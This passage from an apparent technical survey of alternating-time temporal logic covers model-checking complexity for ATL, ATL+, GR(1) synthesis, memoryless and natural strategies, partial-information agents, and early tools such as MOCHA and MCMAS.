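The PSPACE algorithm in the first row keeps track of which "eventually" conditions have already come true. For example, if the coalition's goal is GFp₁ ∨ (GFp₂ ∧ Fp₃), then once a run has visited a state with p₃, the coalition only needs GFp₁ ∨ GFp₂. The algorithm solves this simpler game first, then replaces each p₃ state in the original game with an immediate win or loss, depending on the result from that state. With k such conditions there may be 2^k games to solve, but the recursion is at most k levels deep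 and can reuse its memory.

### GR(1): assumptions and guarantees that recur

In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a narrower form, general reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), for synthesizing hardware. A GR(1) condition has m assumptions about the environment and n guarantees by the system:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each pᵢ and qᵢ combines propositions without temporal operators. Rules about single steps, such as "never give two grants at once", are built into the game as limits on each side's moves. The standard ATL* example, "requests stop or grants recur for ever", is a GR(1) condition with one assumption and one guarantee, because FG ¬req ∨ GF grant is equivalent to GF req → GF grant.

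Other requirements fit after a small change. G(req → F grant) requires an answer to every request. The designer can add a variable, "pending", that becomes true when a request is unanswered and false at the next grant, and then write GF ¬pending. Pnueli's arbiter, which lends a resource to two clients, does not need the extra variable. Each client keeps its request up until it gets a grant, so the guarantee can be written as GF(reqᵢ ↔ grantᵢ), and the assumption that clients return the resource becomes GF ¬(reqᵢ ∧ grantᵢ).

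The algorithm for GR(1) games starts with the set Z of all states and repeats two steps until Z stops changing, without building an automaton.

1. For each guarantee q, grow a set Y, which is empty at first. Add every state where q is true and the coalition can keep the next state in Z. Add every state from which the coalition can force the next state into Y. Also add any group of states in which one particular assumption is false throughout, if the coalition can make sure that the run either stays in the group or moves into Y.
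2. Remove from Z every state that is missing from Y for at least one guarantee.

A run that stays in such a group for ever breaks an assumption, so the coalition wins it.

To apply these steps to the railway crossing, suppose that the controller may grant or delay a request but may not deny it, and consider ⟨⟨train⟩⟩(GF ¬request → GF in), where the assumption means that the controller does not delay forever. Y first gains "inside", where the guarantee is true, and then "cleared", from which the train can enter. "Asking" joins next because the assumption is false there and the controller can only stay or move to "cleared". "Outside" joins last because the train can ask for entry. Z keeps all four states, so the formula is true everywhere.

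If the controller may also deny requests, "asking" cannot join, because a denial leads to "outside", which is not in Y. Z shrinks to "inside" and "cleared". In the next round "inside" drops out, since the controller can reopen the gate and send the train outside. Without "inside", "cleared" drops out too. Z is now empty, so the formula is false in every state.

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar gave a time bound of N³ for a design with N states. In 2012, with Roderick Bloem and Barbara Jobstmann, they improved the bound to O(N²) set operations. Neither bound is exponential in the length of the condition, but N itself is exponential in the number of variables.

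Their main case study was the arbiter of AMBA AHB, a bus standard from the chip designer ARM that lets up to 16 units take turns starting transfers. The specification needs assumptions about the connected devices, such as GF ready ("ready" is signaled infinitely often), because a device that never signals "ready" would block the bus forever. Bloem and colleagues described this arbiter in 2007 as one of the first two industrial examples that anyone had synthesized automatically from a specification.

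GR(1) cannot express every fairness assumption. In the crossing where the controller may deny requests, the train can succeed under strong fairness. The condition is then

(GF request → GF grant) → GF in

The assumption is now itself an implication. A deterministic parity automaton for this condition needs four priorities: 0 for "in", 1 for a grant, 2 for a request and 3 for anything else. Three priorities are enough for every GR(1) condition, so adding variables that record the past cannot turn this condition into a GR(1) condition.

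A designer might use the simpler GF grant → GF in, which has the GR(1) form. But the train can then win by never asking for entry. No grants occur, so the assumption GF grant is false and the condition is true even though the train stays outside forever. A GR(1) specification can therefore be realizable for a reason the designer did not intend, and the designer has to choose assumptions that the system cannot make false by its own moves.

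### ATL+ and a mistake about memory

ATL+ lies between ATL and ATL*. Its path formulas may combine temporal operators with "and", "or" and "not" but may not nest them, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(Fp₁ ∧ Fp₂ ∧ (p₃ U p₄)). Every ATL+ formula has an equivalent in ATL with the "release" operator, so what ATL+ offers is brevity. For two goals, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq) becomes

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F((p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fq) ∨ (q ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp))

The translation lists every order in which the coalition might reach its goals. Ten goals have 3,628,800 orders.

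In 2004 Pierre-Yves Schobbens claimed that model checking for ATL+ is Δ₃ᵖ-complete, both for agents without memory and for agents with perfect recall. Laroussinie and colleagues extended the claim in 2007 to models with a fixed number of agents. Their algorithm, which they spelled out in the journal version, guesses a memoryless strategy for the coalition and checks the runs that remain possible. The justification for agents with perfect recall seemed simple, because ATL+ translates into ATL, and ATL formulas have the same truth values with and without memory.

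In 2010 Bulling and Jamroga showed that this is wrong for agents with memory and the problem is PSPACE-complete. In *Modelling and Verifying Abilities of Rational Agents* (2010), Bulling explains the error. The ATL translation can contain exponentially many quantifiers, and each may need a different memoryless strategy. A coalition that follows the original formula has to switch between these strategies as it reaches its goals, which takes memory. Guessing one order of goals and one strategy for each goal does not fix the argument, because the best order can depend on what the opponents do.

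Their proof of PSPACE-hardness uses quantified Boolean formulas, whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An example is ∃x₁∀x₂((x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁)). The game has three stages:

1. The players give the variables their values in order, the coalition for ∃ and the opponent for ∀. For each variable xᵢ, the run passes through a state labelled either xᵢ or notxᵢ.
2. They move down through the formula. The coalition picks a side at each "or" and the opponent at each "and", until a single variable or negated variable is left.
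3. The player who owns that variable gives its value again. The run reaches a state labelled "yes" if this value makes the chosen part true.

The path formula requires that the coalition never gives one of its variables two different values and that, if the opponent is also consistent, the run reaches "yes". Consistency for xᵢ is G¬xᵢ ∨ G¬notxᵢ, which has no nested temporal operators. In the example, the opponent makes x₂ false. Both brackets contain x₂, so whichever one the coalition picks, the opponent can steer to x₂ and repeat "false". The coalition loses, which is the correct result because the example formula is false. The game's states do not store the values from the first stage, so the coalition can repeat them correctly only if it remembers them.

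For the upper bound, Bulling and Jamroga limited the game to a fixed number of rounds, the number of states times the number of temporal conditions, and evaluated the formula on the resulting finite path. They argued that a coalition gains nothing from repeating a loop in which no condition is settled. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Game-theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking*, found that the opponent can gain from such a loop. Their counterexample uses the condition Gp₁ ∨ Fp₂, and a model with three states shows the effect. In the first state p₁ is true, and the opponent may stay or leave. Leaving leads to a second state where neither proposition is true, and then to a third where p₂ is true forever. Every infinite run satisfies the condition. But the limit is 3 × 2 = 6 states, and if the opponent spends five of them in the first state, the path ends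 in the second. By then p₁ has failed and p₂ has not yet occurred, so the coalition wrongly loses.

Goranko and colleagues repaired the proof by letting the players extend the path in turns. At each point the condition has a provisional value, the one it would have if the run ended there. The player who dislikes this value may continue after announcing a limit on the number of steps. A limit of at most the number of states times the length of the formula is always enough. In the example, the condition is provisionally true in the first state, the opponent makes it false by leaving, and the coalition makes it permanently true by reaching p₂. The value can change at most as many times as there are conditions to settle, so the game ends after polynomially many steps. An alternating machine can play it in polynomial time, and alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE.

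Their analysis also shows that model checking is PTIME-complete if each quantifier has at most k conditions, for a fixed k. The coalition only has to remember whether each condition is true, false or still open. That gives 3^k combinations, and the 2^k in which every condition is settled need no further memory, so 3^k − 2^k memory states are enough. For k = 1 this is one state, consistent with ATL needing no memory. For k = 10 it is 58,025, whereas full ATL* can require doubly exponential memory.

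Bulling uses a similar argument about loops to show that model checking is also in PSPACE for an extension of ATL+ with conditions of the form GFp. The server requirement ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬req ∨ GF grant) belongs to this extension, since FG ¬req is the negation of GF req. This requirement, the best-known example of a property that needs ATL*, can therefore be checked without the doubly exponential algorithm.

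### Strategies without memory

The algorithm that failed for ATL+ is correct for all of ATL* if agents have no memory. In Schobbens's notation for such variants, as presented by Jamroga and Penczek, I or i stands for perfect or imperfect information, and R or r for perfect recall or none. ATL*_Ir is ATL* for agents who see the whole state and remember nothing. Model checking ATL*_Ir is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL*.

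To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one move for every member of A in every state.
2. Delete all transitions that do not fit these moves.
3. Use the CTL* procedure to check whether every remaining run satisfies ψ.
4. If some run does not, try the next choice of moves.

A memoryless strategy is a list of moves no longer than the description of the model, so the algorithm can try every such strategy in polynomial space. Once the coalition's moves are fixed, the model is a closed system, so the algorithm needs no deterministic automaton. The lower bound comes from the empty coalition, for which the problem is CTL* model checking. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* that model checking is also PSPACE-complete in a harder setting, a probabilistic ATL* in which agents have partial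 information and the coalition plays deterministic memoryless strategies.

This restriction removes some simple abilities. For example, a robot a is in a building with a hall and two rooms. From the hall it can go left or right, and from either room it can only return to the hall. Proposition p is true in the left room and q in the right room.

| Formula, starting in the hall | With perfect recall | Without memory |
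|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq) | true | false |

A robot with memory can go left, return to the hall and then go right. Without memory, it has to make the same choice every time it is in the hall, so it keeps visiting the same room. A single bit recording whether it has already gone left would be enough for it to visit both rooms.

Model checking with memoryless strategies is in PSPACE, but that class describes growth in the model and formula together. If the formula stays fixed and the model grows, memoryless strategies can be the harder case. With one agent and perfect recall, checking ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq) takes a few graph searches to find a path that reaches p and then q, or q and then p. A memoryless agent must always take the same exit from a given state, so it needs a path that reaches both without repeating a state. Steven Fortune, John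 Hopcroft and James Wyllie proved in 1980 that deciding whether a directed graph has such a path, from one given node through a second to a third, is NP-complete. Model checking this one short formula is therefore NP-hard with memoryless strategies but takes polynomial time with perfect recall. The usual defence of high-complexity logics is that formulas are short and models are large, and here that defence favours perfect recall.

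An engineer can give a memoryless agent a limited memory by adding that memory to the model. Goranko and colleagues note that a strategy with m memory states is memoryless on the product of the model and the memory. The robot's product model has two copies of each location, one for each value of the bit. The model grows by a factor of m, which is manageable for one bit but infeasible for strategies that need 2^(2^n) memory states.

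### Strategies short enough to follow

A memoryless strategy can still be too complicated for a person to learn, since in a model with a million states it may prescribe a million unrelated moves. In 2017 Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano proposed natural strategies, which limit the length of the agent's instructions. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition is true, make this move". The agent uses the first rule that applies, and the condition of the last rule is always true. The size of the strategy is the total length of its conditions. The quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k means that coalition A has a strategy of size at most k that guarantees the path formula.

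In the basic version, conditions depend on which propositions are true in the current state. In the version with recall, the conditions are regular expressions that describe patterns in the history. With recall, whenever the robot with two rooms is in the hall, it can follow the list "if you have been in the left room, go right; otherwise, go left."

The definition suits questions about human users. With a ticket machine, ⟨⟨passenger⟩⟩F ticket may be true only because of a long sequence of menu choices that few passengers would find. ⟨⟨passenger⟩⟩^≤10 F ticket is true only if a short list of instructions leads to a ticket from the starting state, whatever the machine does.

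For the basic version, the complexity depends on how the bound k enters the problem:

- If k is fixed, there are only polynomially many lists to try. With 20 available symbols, for instance, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five symbols. For ATL formulas, the algorithm trims the model according to each list and runs a CTL check, so the total time is polynomial.
- If k is part of the input, an algorithm can guess the list and then run the same check. Model checking for ATL formulas is then in Δ₂ᵖ, which allows polynomial time with calls to a procedure for NP problems.
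- For ATL* path formulas, a CTL* check replaces the CTL check, and the problem is in PSPACE.

With a fixed bound, the time to model-check ATL* grows only exponentially with the length of the formula and polynomially with the size of the model. This avoids both the doubly exponential growth that comes with perfect recall and the NP-hardness, for a fixed formula, of model checking with unrestricted memoryless strategies. In 2019 Jamroga, Malvone and Murano extended natural strategies to agents with partial information, and almost all the complexity results carried over.

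A positive answer remains valid if the agent can use longer strategies than the bound allows, because it can still use the short one, but a negative answer may become wrong. This matters in security, where the requirement is often that an attacker cannot succeed. The formula ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩^≤10 F breach may be true only because every successful attack takes more than ten symbols to describe, and an attacker who runs a program is not limited to plans that a person can remember.

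## Compact models and agents with partial information (2002–2026)

Restricting formulas or strategies reduces the complexity that comes from the formula, but two other difficulties come from the model. Engineers describe systems with variables and rules, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the description. Agents also usually see only part of the state. A card player, for example, does not see the other players' hands.

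### Models written with variables

Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006), in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, measured the complexity of ATL model checking in the size of the engineer's description of the system instead of the size of the written-out model. They used SRML, a simplified version of the input language of MOCHA, an early ATL model checker. An SRML system consists of modules, and each variable belongs to exactly one module. A module has a list of commands such as "if x is true, make x false", and at each step it picks one command whose condition is true.

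They proved that ATL model checking over SRML is EXPTIME-complete. It is in EXPTIME because a program can write out the whole model in exponential time and then run the ordinary ATL algorithm on it. For the lower bound, they used a game in which two players own separate sets of variables and take turns. On each turn, a player may change one of its own variables, and a player wins by making a given Boolean formula W true with its move. Deciding whether player 2 can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. The game needs only three modules, one for each player and one that records whose turn it is, and the question becomes

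⟨⟨2⟩⟩(¬W U (W ∧ turn₁))

where turn₁ is true when player 1 moves next, so that player 2 must have made the winning move. If each player has 20 variables, the description fits on a page or two, but the model has 2^41 states, about 2.2 trillion. By the time hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

On explicit models, CTL and ATL model checking both take O(m·l) time. On compact models, ATL model checking is probably harder, because CTL model checking is only PSPACE-complete there. This may explain why the first ATL tools, as Steve Kremer and Jean-François Raskin reported, took an exceptionally long time to check simple properties of small protocols and sometimes did not finish.

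Van der Hoek and colleagues also found that, on compact models, ATL model checking has the same complexity as deciding whether an ATL formula is true in every model, which is a theorem prover's task. The same match holds for Coalition Logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X (PSPACE-complete), and for formulas with no temporal operators (coNP-complete, where coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are quick to verify). Model checking had seemed much easier than theorem proving because its complexity was measured against the size of the written-out model.

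The complexity class of ATL* does not change. A description of length k gives a model of size at most 2^O(k), counting transitions. Substituting this into the bound |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)) gives

(2^O(k))^(2^O(|ψ|)) = 2^(k · 2^O(|ψ|)).

The exponent is k times a single exponential, so the bound is still doubly exponential. The lower bound also holds, because the structure in the hardness proof has constant size and can easily be described with a few variables. ATL* model checking is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete on both kinds of model. ATL model checking no longer has a polynomial bound, but its complexity is still one exponential lower than that of ATL*.

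For a fixed formula, the substitution gives a running time exponential in k, and the exponent can be large. The next table uses a formula of length 3, measures a model's size by its number of states, and sets all hidden constants to 1.

| Variables | States | ATL, 3·\|S\| steps | ATL* bound, \|S\|^8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3 million | about 1.5 × 10^48 |
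| 30 | about 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 1.8 × 10^72 |

### Many agents

The Δ₃ᵖ result of Laroussinie and colleagues for systems with many agents applies to models in which each state has an ordered list of rules, such as "if all 50 agents vote yes, go to 'open'; otherwise stay here". The first rule whose condition is true determines the next state.

With such rules, a single backward step of the ATL algorithm becomes hard. To decide whether a coalition can force the next state into a given set, the algorithm must check whether the coalition has moves that work against all moves of the other agents. Problems of the form "is there an X such that for all Y" are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. The algorithm solves polynomially many of them, which places ATL model checking in Δ₃ᵖ.

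The question is easier in the older model, whose moves are sets of states. Once the coalition has chosen its sets, the opponents can bring about a state in the intersection of those sets exactly if each opponent has a move containing that state. The algorithm can check this one opponent at a time, so finding the coalition's moves is in NP, and ATL model checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

### What an agent cannot see

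All these results assume that every agent sees the whole state. To model partial information, a designer specifies for each agent which states look the same to it. The agent must then choose the same move after any two histories that look the same to it at every step.

A safe has a four-digit code, and a thief may dial one code per step. The model has 10,000 locked states, one for each code, and the thief cannot tell them apart. In one version, a wrong code sets off an alarm and the safe stays shut forever. In the other, the thief may keep trying. The formula to check in both versions is ⟨⟨thief⟩⟩F open.

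| The thief | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| sees the code | true | true |
| does not see the code but remembers failed attempts | false | true |
| does not see the code and remembers nothing | false | false |

A model checker that assumes full information would report that the thief can open every safe, because he has a winning move in each state. With full information, memory does not change the truth value of ATL formulas, but under partial information a thief without memory dials the same code forever.

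The table uses the subjective reading of the formula, which requires one strategy that works from every state the thief considers possible. The objective reading requires only that some strategy works from the actual state. If the code is 4821, "dial 4821" works, so the formula is objectively true even for a thief who has one attempt and doesn't know the code. The subjective reading suits questions about what an agent can knowingly achieve.

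For a single agent with perfect recall, an algorithm can track the set of states the agent still considers possible after each step. For the thief, this set shrinks by one code with each failed attempt. The agent always knows its own set, so the game on these sets has full information. A model with n states has up to 2^n sets, or about a million for 20 states. Alur and colleagues proved that ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete if every quantifier names a single agent and that agent can observe everything its goal mentions. The problem is EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed formula.

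### Two agents and a Turing machine

This method fails for coalitions. In an example from Jamroga and Penczek, two robots push a carriage around a track with three positions. One robot sees only the floor's colour and cannot tell position 0 from position 2. The other sees only its texture and cannot tell position 0 from position 1. If they pooled their observations, they would always know the position. But each robot must act on its own view, so to coordinate, each must consider what the other might be seeing, what the other thinks its partner might be seeing, and so on.

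Alur and colleagues reported that ATL model checking with perfect recall and partial information is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every input. They credited the result to Mihalis Yannakakis, who had told them about it privately, but for years nobody published a proof. Dima and Ţiplea published one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). From any Turing machine, they build a model with three agents in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine runs forever after starting on an empty tape. An algorithm for this model-checking problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

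The model has finitely many states, but the tape may need unlimited space. The proof stores the tape across the different runs that are possible at the same moment. Agent 3 chooses which run happens, and each run corresponds to one cell of the tape or to a separator between two cells. Agents 1 and 2 do not see this choice, and their views overlap:

- Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right.
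- Agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right.

Suppose the machine is in state q and its head is on cell 2, which contains b. Its rule is to write b′, move right and enter state q′. The model needs two steps to carry this out.

| | Cell 1 | Separator | Cell 2 | Separator | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a | – | b, head in state q | – | c |
| After one step | a | – | b′ | q′ on its way right | c |
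| After two steps | a | – | b′ | – | c, head in state q′ |

In the run for cell 2, agent 1 has to play the move "q to q′, right", because every other move leads to an error state where ok is false. The separator to the right looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 must play the same move there, which puts the separator into a state that records the move. At the next step, agent 2 has to play "q to q′, right" at the separator. Cell 3 looks the same to agent 2, so agent 2 plays the same move there, and the head arrives in cell 3. For moves to the left, the two agents swap roles. The agents can keep ok true by imitating the machine if it runs forever, but if it halts, there is no safe move at the head's position and ok becomes false.

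The undecidability result also implies that some coalitions need unlimited memory. To decide ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, a program could run two searches side by side. One would try strategies with more and more memory, checking each by ordinary model checking. The other would test whether all strategies fail within t steps, for larger and larger t. If finite memory were always enough for a winning coalition, one of the searches would always end, making the problem decidable. Since the problem is undecidable, some models must let two agents win, but not with finite controllers. With full information, a finite controller is always enough.

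### Restrictions that restore decidability

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic*, name two traditional ways of making such problems easier. One is to arrange the agents in a hierarchy where each sees everything the agents below it see. The other is to make all actions public.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that ATL* model checking is decidable when the agents' information forms a hierarchy. Their proof uses a general theorem that transfers decidability results for multiplayer games to ATL*. In the Turing machine proof, neither agent sees everything the other sees, so the chain of similar-looking runs can continue without end. If agent 1 saw everything agent 2 sees, any two runs that looked the same to agent 1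 would also look the same to agent 2, and the chain could never leave the set of runs that agent 2 confuses. A decidable problem can still take a very long time to solve. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that the related problem of synthesizing a hierarchy of communicating programs is decidable, but the time their method takes grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Verification is much easier when actions are public. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, proved that it is then 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL* with full information, even if formulas can also refer to what agents know. In Battleships, one of their examples, the positions of the ships are secret but every shot is announced, so the players are uncertain only about the starting position. Two histories can look alike only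 if the same shots occurred in both, so an algorithm has to compare at most one history for each starting state. The Turing machine proof, by contrast, relies on an unlimited number of similar-looking runs and on agent 3 choosing a run in secret.

Many systems combine public and private actions, as when poker players bet publicly while two of them collude through private messages. *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) extends decidability to systems with a limited amount of private action. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* identifies another decidable class, in which processes may share data privately. Its intended applications include attacks by colluding parties.

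### Agents without memory

Model checking is also decidable for agents without memory, whatever they can see. As with full information, the algorithm can try every strategy. A strategy is now a table with one move for each view an agent can have, so 20 views and three moves give 3^20 tables, or about 3.5 billion.

The ATL algorithm for full information avoids this search by working backwards one state at a time, which does not work here because choosing a move in one state fixes the move in every state that looks the same. Jamroga and Dix (2006) proved in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᵖ-complete* that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for ATL. It is in Δ₂ᵖ because a polynomial-time algorithm can go through the subformulas and, for each one, use an NP solver to check whether a suitable table exists. For ATL*, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for forgetful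 agents who see everything.

When there are many agents and the model does not list every combination of moves, ATL model checking is no longer harder with partial information than with full information, provided the agents have no memory. *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* reports that the problem is Δ₃ᵖ-complete in both cases. Either way, the model checker has to search through combinations of moves.

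### Partial information on compact models

Users of model checkers such as MCMAS face both difficulties, because they write compact models of agents who see only part of the state. Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su concluded in 2015 that, for such models, ATL and ATL* model checking are both NEXP-complete when agents have no memory. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (2026), He, Mittelmann and colleagues found errors in both halves of the argument and proved that the correct class is P^NEXP.

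P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may put yes-or-no questions to a solver for NEXP problems. It contains NEXP and lies within EXPSPACE, and therefore within 2EXPTIME. The extra power comes from being able to use a "no" answer as well as a "yes". Consider a requirement for a bank:

⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F paid ∧ ¬⟨⟨thief⟩⟩F open

Writing down the customer's strategy, an exponentially long table, is enough to prove the first half. Proving the second half requires showing that every strategy of the thief fails, and nobody knows how to do this in general with an exponentially long proof. A P^NEXP algorithm queries its oracle about each half separately and negates the second answer.

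The lower bound in the 2015 paper relied on a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xf, which concerns a single step. He and colleagues point out that checking such formulas is in PSPACE under the objective reading, because only the coalition's moves in the current state matter and any legal choice there can be completed to a full strategy. The upper bound also failed, because the exponential-time computation that Huang, Chen and Su described switches polynomially many times between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". Computations of this kind define the class AEXP(poly), which contains NEXP and may be larger.

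The algorithm for the corrected upper bound writes out the exponentially large model and evaluates the subformulas from the inside out. For each formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ and each state, it uses an NP solver to decide whether there is a strategy table under which no run violates ψ. The solver can check a proposed table with a Büchi automaton for ¬ψ. The automaton may be exponentially large in ψ, but so is the written-out model, so the automaton does not raise the overall complexity class. ATL* is therefore no harder than ATL here, although it appears to be harder on explicit models.

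The lower bound uses the problem of finding the last bit of the alphabetically last solution to a formula with many solutions, each a string of bits. The value of each bit depends on the bits before it, and testing whether a given beginning can be completed to a solution is itself a NEXP problem. In the model, the coalition claims values for the earlier bits, and an opponent may challenge one of them. If the coalition claimed a 1, it must go on to win from that earlier stage. If it claimed a 0, the formula being checked uses a negated quantifier to require that the coalition have no winning strategy from that stage. He and colleagues say they used the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol to help with the proofs.

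Checking one-step formulas is PSPACE-complete under the objective reading but P^NEXP-complete under the subjective one. The subjective reading is harder because it requires a single strategy to work in up to exponentially many states that look alike to the agents.

The table lists the complexity classes of model checking for the settings covered so far. The problem is complete for the listed class in every decidable case, and the number of agents is fixed for explicit models with full information.

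| Agents | Logic | Explicit model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| full information, perfect recall | ATL | PTIME | EXPTIME |
| full information, perfect recall | ATL* | 2EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |
| partial information, no memory | ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| partial information, no memory | ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| partial information, perfect recall | ATL or ATL* | undecidable | undecidable |

MCMAS supports ATL for forgetful agents with partial information but not ATL*. He and colleagues suggest this may be because the two logics differ in complexity on explicit models. Since that difference disappears on compact models, they propose investigating whether MCMAS could be extended to ATL* efficiently. The result does not include running times, and P^NEXP model checking is still intractable in the worst case.

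### Answers that may be "unknown"

Model checking is undecidable for agents with perfect recall and partial information, so any method that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must sometimes decline to answer. Researchers have therefore developed methods that can also answer "unknown", and they try to make that answer rare.

One way to get such answers is to check two easier problems. Giving the coalition full information can only increase its abilities, so if it fails even then, it also fails with partial information. Taking away its memory can only reduce them, so if it succeeds without memory, it also succeeds with perfect recall. If neither check settles the matter, the answer is "unknown". (For a quantifier under a negation, the two checks swap roles.)

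Both versions of the safe come out as "unknown", because a thief who sees the code succeeds and a thief without memory fails, whether there is one attempt or an unlimited number. The correct answer is false for one attempt and true for unlimited attempts. Giving the thief a counter with 10,000 values settles the unlimited case, because the thief can then dial all the codes in turn with no other memory. No amount of memory settles the one-attempt case, because the thief lacks information, so a tool that only kept adding memory would never reach an answer for it.

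In *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone replace a partial-information model with a simpler full-information one, in which a formula can be true, false or undefined. If the formula is true or false in the simpler model, it has the same value in the original. If it is undefined, they refine the simpler model and try again.

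Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, look for parts of the original model that are easier to check. Their procedure generates sub-models in which some subformula is true and can be verified by an algorithm, then uses CTL* model checking to draw a conclusion about the whole model. They implemented the procedure in a tool and proved that it is in the same complexity class as ATL* model checking with full information, so its worst case is doubly exponential. It can also fail to reach a conclusion.

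A third truth value is also useful when the model itself is uncertain. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, allow any number of truth values, ordered or partly ordered. In their example, drones measure air pollution in a city, and the readings might be "highly", "much", "little" or "not at all" polluted. Another value can stand for conflicting evidence from different sensors. For a large class of formulas, they translate many-valued verification into ordinary yes-or-no questions. With four ordered levels, for example, three questions are enough to determine whether the value is at least "little", at least "much", or "highly". The computation needed for verification grows only linearly with the number of truth values, but each yes-or-no question is as hard as before.

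## Strategy Logic and the first tools (1998–2015)

The first software for checking strategic abilities handled plain ATL. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues released MOCHA in 1998. It takes a system written as modules with variables and evaluates ATL formulas by searching backwards from the goal. MOCHA treats every agent as seeing the whole state, so its answers hold for agents with or without memory. Until 2015 no tool could check full ATL*.

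### MCMAS

The first version of MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, came out in 2003 as open-source software. Users write models in a language called ISPL. Each agent has local states, a list of actions, a protocol that specifies which actions are available in each local state, and a rule for its next local state given all agents' actions.

MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs whose nodes each test one true-or-false variable. Identical parts of the graph are merged, so a small BDD can represent a very large set if the set is regular. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) report in *MCMAS* that models of business services with up to 10¹² states caused no difficulty.

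One of their examples is an old Chinese puzzle. A king and his general, Tian Ji, each have a fast, a medium and a slow horse, and each of the king's horses is faster than Tian Ji's horse of the same class. The king always runs his horses from fastest to slowest. MCMAS finds ⟨⟨Tian Ji⟩⟩F win true and outputs a winning strategy: Tian Ji races his slow horse against the king's fast one and loses, then beats the medium horse with his fast one and the slow horse with his medium one. With one of the four variable orders they tried, a version with 35 horses took about 41 minutes, but one with 40 horses took under four minutes. Lomuscio and colleagues explain that the larger model is more regular, which suits BDDs.

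MCMAS lets users choose whether an agent must act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. Without that requirement, an agent may pick a different action in each global state, even when its local state is the same. The thief who does not know the safe's code would then count as able to open it, though only by a lucky guess. With the requirement, MCMAS searches the possible strategies for a single one that works from every initial state. In both modes, agents remember only what their local state records.

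### What ATL* cannot express

Researchers wanted a logic more expressive than ATL* before any tool could check ATL* itself. In ATL*, the quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ picks strategies for a coalition, and a quantifier nested inside it discards them, so a formula cannot name a strategy and use it again.

Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, give the example of a server that controls a resource shared by several clients. The server needs a policy under which no two clients ever use the resource at once and every client always has some way of getting access. The obvious attempt in ATL* is

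⟨⟨server⟩⟩G(exclusive ∧ ⟨⟨client 1⟩⟩F access₁ ∧ ⟨⟨client 2⟩⟩F access₂)

The quantifier ⟨⟨client 1⟩⟩ treats all other agents as opponents, including the server, which no longer has to follow its policy. If the server can refuse everyone, the formula is false, however good the policy is.

A Nash equilibrium raises the same problem. It assigns each agent a strategy such that no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. A formula that expresses this must relate the run in which every agent follows its assigned strategy to the runs in which one agent deviates and the others keep their strategies.

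Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero and colleagues extended it to any number of agents who move at the same time. Their version adds to LTL the quantifiers ∃x ("there is a strategy x") and ∀x ("for every strategy x"), and the binding (a, x), which makes agent a follow strategy x. With two agents a and b, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ becomes ∃x∀y (a, x)(b, y)ψ. If a has the goal α and b has the goal β, an equilibrium exists when this formula is true:

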